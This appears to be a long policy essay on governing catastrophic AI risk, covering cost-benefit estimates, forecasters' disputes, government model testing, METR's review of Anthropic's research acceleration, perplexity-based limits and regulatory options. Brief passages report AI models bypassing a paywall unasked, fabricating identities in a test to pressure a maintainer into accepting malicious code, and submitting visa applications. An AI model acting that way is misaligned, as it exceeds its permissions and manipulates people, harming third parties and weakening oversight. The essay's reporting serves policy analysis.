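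A risk several times lower than Ord's is quite plausible. In a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly (Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). If that risk is spread evenly over the years, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least one in 2,400 per decade with slow progress and one in 480 with rapid progress. These are minimums because they assume that only 10% of people would die.

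### Jones's estimates

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a society should spend on the risk from AI if it cares only about people already alive. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats AI as a single gamble at the end of a period of *T* years. The chance of extinction is δ₀ if society does nothing. If it spends a share *x* of its income each year, the chance falls to

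δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

where φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove and α measures how well the money works. In his central case, the risk is 1% over ten years and money can remove half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Jones finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

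| Change from the central case | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Society also values one future generation, as large as the present one | 29.5% |
| The risk is 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending is five times less effective | Nothing |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

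The percentages seem far too high on Jones's own figures. He estimates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The model appears to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If it included the cost of all ten years, the best level of spending in the central case would be zero, and the risk would have to be about 10% to justify spending 15.8%.

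His simpler argument does not have this problem. If a life is worth $10 million, it is worth paying $100,000 per person to remove a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 6% of average income. This is an upper limit, because it assumes the money removes the whole risk. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%.

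The main question is how much the money would reduce the risk. Jones's central case assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by at least a tenth of a percentage point, which is about 30 times as much per dollar. Both estimates could be right for different sets of projects, since the first few billion dollars can pay for the most promising research and later money has to go to weaker projects. So a government could have good reason to spend $10 billion on AI safety but not 1% of GDP.

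Counting only people alive today can also favour taking more risk. Someone who is 70 may die of a disease that advanced AI would have cured, so a long delay could be very bad for them, while a longtermist can accept waiting. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model by Jones in which explosive growth from AI is worth some risk of extinction if people expect to live much longer because of it, or if they still value extra wealth highly as they get richer. So if an advocate persuades a minister to rely on cost-benefit analysis, the analysis may sometimes favour going faster.

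*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a further problem with relying on people's own preferences. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. In the paper's model, a higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, commented on a draft of their chapter. He sympathized with the idea that the interests of people alive today justify substantial spending, but he doubted that the numbers were quite enough. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about £2 million, also roughly a fifth of the American figure, so the package would be worth about 1/25 as much to Britain. Even in the United States, many of the measures could fail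 a cost-benefit test individually if the package's average benefit is only slightly above its cost.

The authors replied that their assumptions were deliberately cautious, and that each measure would plausibly pass with more reasonable ones. The whole package would still fall slightly short for Britain if it paid alone, since even a benefit of 20 times the cost becomes 0.8 times when divided by 25. They suggested that countries share the cost, as in the agreement to protect the ozone layer. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that needing one weakens the case.

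He also thought that cost-benefit analysis has some influence with civil servants but little with voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. The authors replied that they were proposing a test for which policies to fund, and that advocates could use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to win support for policies that pass it. This seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement. For example, a treasury official can check a policy's costs and benefits while a politician promotes it as a way to protect children. Neither side can determine by calculation which appeals work on lawmakers, because that is an empirical question.

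Ord's deeper objection was that many moral views give extinction special weight without demanding extreme sacrifices. Someone might see their generation as a partner in a chain going back 10,000 generations, with a duty not to break it. Others might care equally about all future people but limit how much a government can force anyone to give up for them. Ord proposed raising global spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term goal. The authors accepted that some longtermist arguments do not demand too much, but replied that a government cannot use these arguments to determine how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding.

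Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, and not to push in private for more than citizens would support. They fear that the public may otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to burden people today for the sake of the future, and exclude them from policy altogether. Ord thought this argued against a position no serious advocate holds. He also saw nothing undemocratic about leaders moving ahead of public opinion on moral grounds, as some did in ending slavery.

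### Sceptics of the risk estimates

Some critics reject the probabilities themselves. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways. They can use past frequencies, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. They can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when estimating the danger from large asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Otherwise they have to rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%.

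A forecaster's record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of AI risk are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. They also suspect that the estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to go into AI research. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and in their view a guess is not enough. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development.

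The tournament's early results support Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. But the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor would if they had to choose. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance.

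Some of the spread in these estimates comes from people estimating different things. Ord's 10% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, the tournament's 3% covers only extinction, and the 2026 survey asked about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single probability can mislead unless its time horizon, assumptions and endpoint are clear. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities alongside scenarios, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable by showing who predicts AI progress well. This works better for progress than for extinction, because no one would be alive after an extinction to check the forecasts.

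Governments cannot avoid judging the risk. A government that spends nothing is acting as though the risk were tiny or impossible to reduce, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a judgement without a track record. Their argument is strongest against expensive or coercive measures, which can be worthwhile on one reasonable estimate of the risk and wasteful on another. It is weaker against a $10 billion research programme, which can be worthwhile even if the risk is ten times lower than Ord thinks.

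Another answer is to rely on less extreme events, as Shulman and Thornley do for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. AI has no comparable history, but forecasters agree more about its smaller disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the chance of a $100 billion accident by ten percentage points. Even an official who dismisses the risk of extinction could accept that argument.

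### What the method misses

Cost-benefit analysis gives little support to what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Although a refuge could prevent extinction, it would save too few lives to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

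They propose to fund refuges through "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount citizens would give to uphold a moral commitment. American agencies have already counted something like this. The Justice Department included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and a court rejected an Interior Department measure of environmental damage because it left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Charities would struggle to raise this much, because many people will contribute only if they know others are too.

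The amount could rise if longtermists persuade more people. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose future life would be much better than today. But respondents did not have to pay anything, so their answers are weak evidence that people would accept higher taxes.

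Lock-in is harder to fit into the method than extinction, because the calculation counts only deaths. A regime that used AI to make itself permanent might kill relatively few people, and most of its victims would live long after the present generation, so discounting would shrink their losses to almost nothing. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 100 years away counts for about 5% of the same harm today, and at 7% for about 0.1%.

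People alive today have their own reasons to fear such a regime. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. A government could ask citizens what they would pay to lower that risk. If each American would pay $100 a year, that would justify spending $33 billion a year. This method still measures only what present voters want, so if they stopped caring about later generations, it would stop counting those generations too. That is one reason some reformers want institutions that represent future people directly.

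## Finding out what developers are building

Any estimate of the danger from AI needs evidence, and a few companies hold most of it. Governments also need this evidence to use stronger powers, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on capabilities it can't measure. Requiring companies to share information also burdens them less than restricting what they do, and even someone who thinks the risk is tiny should want the tests that could confirm that.

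A government needs to know, before a model is released, what it can do, because nobody can take back a hacking tool once criminals have used it. It also needs to know about the models that companies use only internally, which are often more capable than any on sale. Finally, it needs to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, because that speed determines how quickly a rule goes out of date.

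Finally, a government needs to hear about incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Milder incidents probably fall below that threshold. For example, Anthropic confirmed that Claude, while collecting Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project, had bypassed a paywall without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, but a regulator could still learn from a case in which a model ignored a barrier.

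### The American and British testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for the federal government, and the AI Security Institute does the same for Britain. Both get access by agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made such agreements under President Biden, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

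The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. These risks come mostly from people misusing a model. Testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons will not show whether the model has doubled the speed of its developer's research.

The British institute also examines how models behave when they act on their own. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said it had investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm. Testers, like developers, evidently need to contain the models they test.

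Britain has spent more on this work than the United States. Its institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Even the British budget is less than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley think the United States should spend on AI safety and governance.

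Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. Developers cooperate partly because governments hold classified knowledge about weapons that a company cannot get elsewhere, and partly because refusing would look bad. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could still provide the model too late for thorough testing. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse.

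### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a more formal but still voluntary route to early access. Federal agencies run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day period.

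"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would comply. Because the period ends with a release, a model the company keeps for itself may never enter it, although the company can ask whether a model under development qualifies. The framework also selects models by their hacking ability, so it could miss one that was dangerous only in biology or in AI research.

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and called such oversight "government overreach". But an analysis on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny from security agencies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced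 models, which probably strengthened that impression.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, but the administration did not publish it. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump asking for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but argue that the public should know the standards and procedures because the government could use this power to restrict access to models. They also warn that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

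There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to pass a published test, and attackers could learn from it. The case is much weaker for the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review lasts, who sees the model and what happens if officials find a problem would not help developers or attackers much, and without that information outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

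### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a frontier developer so far came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They reviewed internal data on training computation, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

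Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
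| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If only released models are counted, the acceleration could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation no longer fits the data once unreleased models are included. A government that watched only product launches would have had later and weaker evidence of the change.

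METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. A 12-fold speed-up for researchers could also be consistent with models improving only twice as fast.

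*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasoning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computation. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times the labour.

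Cotra's admittedly naive extrapolation is that the acceleration could compound into superintelligence within a year. Whether it does depends heavily on bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, but Anthropic redacted METR's details about these bottlenecks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own conclusions depended on it. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, and rivals speeding up would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic, but the redactions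 mean that readers have to take METR's word for the main conclusion.

They also have reasons to check it. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, though no money, and offered a job to one member of the team, who declined. METR disclosed both facts and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on the check.

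The redactions matter more because companies' public accounts can mislead without being false. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

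The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy set two as the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outside review may have hastened that announcement, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be imminent.

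Anthropic's reason for the redactions is about rivals, so it would not justify withholding the same evidence from a government inspector bound to secrecy, as bank examiners are. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also supports this arrangement. Amodei's principles for legislation include something similar, evaluators who work inside developers with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Congress could subpoena the full assessment now, without a new law, but a subpoena only produces documents from one moment, while an on-site inspector would also see the next model.

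Companies have some reason to be wary of such inspectors. Officials can leak information, foreign spies would target them, and a court found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. An inspectorate that the White House could not direct would be easier to trust, and Congress would have to create it.

### Choosing a measure that can trigger a rule

Even an inspector with full access needs a way to decide when a rule applies. SB 53 uses the number of computing operations in training, which is easy to check but doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. These improvements let a developer build a stronger model with the same amount of computation.

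In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that includes those improvements. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its average loss over a text it has not seen before is its log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that power is its perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

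OpenAI measures this on its internal source code. The first two columns below use the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the third converts them.

| Model or result | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
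| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Developers would agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer could apply a limit before training ends, because perplexity helps forecast how strong the finished model will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and his objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity does not capture the effects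 of that stage.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, during which AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

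The other two objections arise because a limit would change developers' incentives. Developers normally want a low score, but under a limit they would want a strong model with a high score. For instance, they could leave some computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 250. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. A body like CAISI could write one and keep it secret.

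It is also hard to know where to set the limit, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity is therefore a poor basis for an automatic ban but a fairly good one for triggering an inspection. The government could require any developer whose model crosses the limit to admit inspectors, who would test the finished model directly. A false alarm would take up a few weeks of inspectors' time, whereas a mistaken ban could cost billions of dollars. The government would still need to test finished models that didn't cross the limit, since some of them could be dangerous.

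### Expertise inside government

Officials who choose test texts and question a company's forecasts need to understand how developers train models, but the people who understand this best can usually earn far more at a developer. The shortage of such people also affects ordinary government work. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from the research group Forethought, warns that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. It argues that as AI improves, a growing gap would leave the government unable to respond to existential dangers and would threaten the legitimacy of democratic institutions. A department that reads reports without AI will struggle to supervise a company whose AI systems produce thousands at a time.

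The gap has narrowed somewhat since then. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal use of AI has accelerated, but that a few large agencies account for most of it. People who don't want more regulation can also support improving the government's understanding of AI. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, lists tracking where AI is heading among the government's essential functions, partly to find rules to remove.

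The main objection is that officials who rely on developers' tools and staff may come to depend on the companies they are supposed to supervise. The Pentagon has already had a version of this problem, because Claude was the only AI system it allowed in classified settings until it signed agreements with several other companies in 2026. That made Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits much harder to work around. The dependence can also be subtler, since an official who hopes to join a developer later has a reason not to annoy it. Wider use of AI could also replace officials who would have refused an abusive order.

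A government that avoided AI would still depend on developers, however, because officials who could not examine a model themselves would have to believe what its developer told them. That is probably worse than depending on developers' products. Forethought worries that if a government waits, a crisis could force it to adopt AI in a hurry, with little time to compare suppliers or test their products. A government that starts earlier can buy from several companies, pay enough to keep some experts of its own, and avoid using a developer's model to evaluate that same developer.

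## Choosing how far to restrain developers

A government that learns of a dangerous model still needs a way to act. The table below orders the main options from weakest to strongest. Stronger options prevent more harm if the danger is real, but do more damage if the government has misjudged it.

| Option | Who can use it | How fast it works | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back on rules and preparing society instead | Any government | Months for research grants, years for replacing weak software in hospitals and power grids | An accident that an obvious rule would have prevented, followed by a rushed law |
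| Voluntary pledges | A head of government, if companies are willing | Weeks | Companies miss deadlines and nothing happens to them |
| Liability | Courts and the people harmed | Old laws apply already, but cases take years | Developers pay settlements and change nothing |
| Continuing duties, as in the EU's AI Act | A legislature and a regulator | Years | Paperwork improves while incidents multiply |
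| Export controls used as a form of licensing | The US Commerce Department | Days | Similar models get different treatment and nobody can explain why |
| Licensing by statute | A legislature and a regulator | A year or more after the law passes | A long queue of untested models, or a regulator that never refuses one |
| A pause or ban | A legislature, ideally together with other countries | At once, on paper | Training moves abroad or into secret |

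### Holding back

In 2023, Karnofsky wrote that most ways a government could get involved in AI made him nervous. He thought nobody knew much about the situations that would matter most, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, so a rule written in ignorance could last for years. He also expected officials to think mainly about beating other countries, in which case involving them could speed up the race. He suggested that governments build expertise, fund research on making AI safe, improve information security and watch AI progress abroad, but leave specific regulations for later.

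The longer a bad rule lasts, the more the worry about writing one should count. In a made-up example, a rule written today has a 40% chance of being badly designed, a rule written next year has a 20% chance, and a bad rule takes ten years to replace. Waiting cuts the expected time under a bad rule from four years to two, but leaves one year with no rule. If a bad rule is about as harmful as no rule, waiting is better. But if the legislature makes the rule expire after two years, waiting cuts the expected time under a bad rule by only about five months and still leaves a year with no rule. An expiry date therefore answers much of Karnofsky's objection, though a good rule might expire too.

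Governments have also been less rigid than Karnofsky feared. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and EU negotiators agreed to postpone part of the AI Act before that part applied. Karnofsky's fear about racing looks better founded. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and again described AI as a race, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the United States had almost no binding federal safety rules at the time, so avoiding regulation had not stopped its government from racing.

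A rule can also become hard to change because it suits the companies it covers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and could have blocked stronger rules later. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates responded angrily, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode supports Karnofsky's worry about early rules, although these critics wanted a stronger law rather than a later one.

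Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the estimates of extinction risk, have a more lasting reason to avoid restrictions. They would rather make society resilient, which means preparing so that an attack or accident does less damage. For example, a government can help hospitals fix software flaws before criminals find them, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences work no matter who builds or runs the model, including foreign developers and hobbyists using free models. They think restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies could make society more fragile, because a single flaw or theft would then affect everyone.

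Resilience is worth funding on almost any view of AI, and a government can fund it and still regulate. But it helps least against the outcomes hardest to undo. A society can recover from a cyberattack if it has kept backups, but it can't recover from extinction, and people who have lost control of the systems that run their defences may be unable to repair those systems. Resilience also takes time to build. If an AI model can find software flaws faster than hospitals can fix them, a short delay in releasing it may do more good than another grant to the hospitals.

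### Voluntary pledges

In September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House that Trump called "morally binding". It contained four commitments but no dates. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The deadlines came in December, after a meeting with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their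 work. A company could meet all the December deadlines without changing any of its models, by naming a team, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a plan.

The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that runs until about 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

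Its leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning is credible because the Commerce Department had already forced a developer to withdraw two models in June. Still, without new rules, companies must guess what would bring a penalty.

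A pledge is most useful when developers would all prefer to be careful but don't trust each other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, no team would choose total safety on its own. A credible auditor could reassure each developer that its rivals were keeping their promises. For that to work, someone other than the developer being audited would have to choose the auditor, or at least set the questions, and the auditor would have to be free to report a failure.

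Pledges do little to restrain a developer that refuses to sign, or one that signs and then finds the promise too expensive to keep. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, which the government should set. Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar argument that month in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomed the companies' suggestion of independent monitors on their premises, but wanted a law requiring every company to have them. Still, a pledge can make a later law easier to write. If all six companies have working auditors by the spring, lawmakers will know roughly what an audit costs and what it finds.

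### Liability

Liability lets developers release what they like but makes them pay for the harm they cause. It needs no new regulator, and California is already suing OpenAI under older laws. New statutes could make cases easier to win. *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, from the law firm Manatt, describes a federal bill that would require developers to guard against reasonably foreseeable harms, make them share liability with the businesses that deploy their models, and let victims sue.

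Under a negligence rule like that one, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when experts disagree about what careful development involves. The SAFE AI Act, a bill that three House members have drafted, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If AI agents attacked a platform, its owners would then not need to prove that anyone at the developer wanted the attack.

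Liability works well for accidents a company can afford to pay for. A developer worth $900 billion could pay for $100 billion in damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to prevent an accident of that size. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion people, the damage at $10 million a life would be about 56,000 times the company's value, which is the most it can lose.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts award punitive damages when a small accident might easily have become a disaster. Suppose that 100 small accidents happen for every disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. If courts added $100 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, developers would pay the whole expected cost of the disaster, probably before it happened. This works only if small accidents happen first. Judges would also have to estimate how close each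 accident came to disaster, which may be as difficult as the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

Even so, liability can support stronger rules. In its review of a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences, provided that the law has no blanket "safe harbor" exempting companies that follow the rules. But the framework stated this as a single principle and left the workable legal standard for later. The exemption is the detail to watch in any bill that developers support, because it would let them avoid uncertain and possibly enormous damages by completing a known amount of paperwork.

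### The EU's AI Act

The EU has gone further by placing continuing duties on developers, though it does not require approval before a release. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

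| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which negotiators agreed to postpone from August 2026 |

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. In the earlier made-up example, a three-month delay cost the developer $10 billion, so a purely selfish developer would rather pay the fine than wait. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market is a stronger threat, since most developers would be reluctant to lose such a large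 market.

The act's main gap is that most of its duties begin when a model reaches the European market. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research would largely escape them, and METR's findings about Anthropic make that use the most worrying. The act also relies heavily on developers to assess their own models. Many follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025. It calls for each company to write a safety framework explaining how it will identify and address risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

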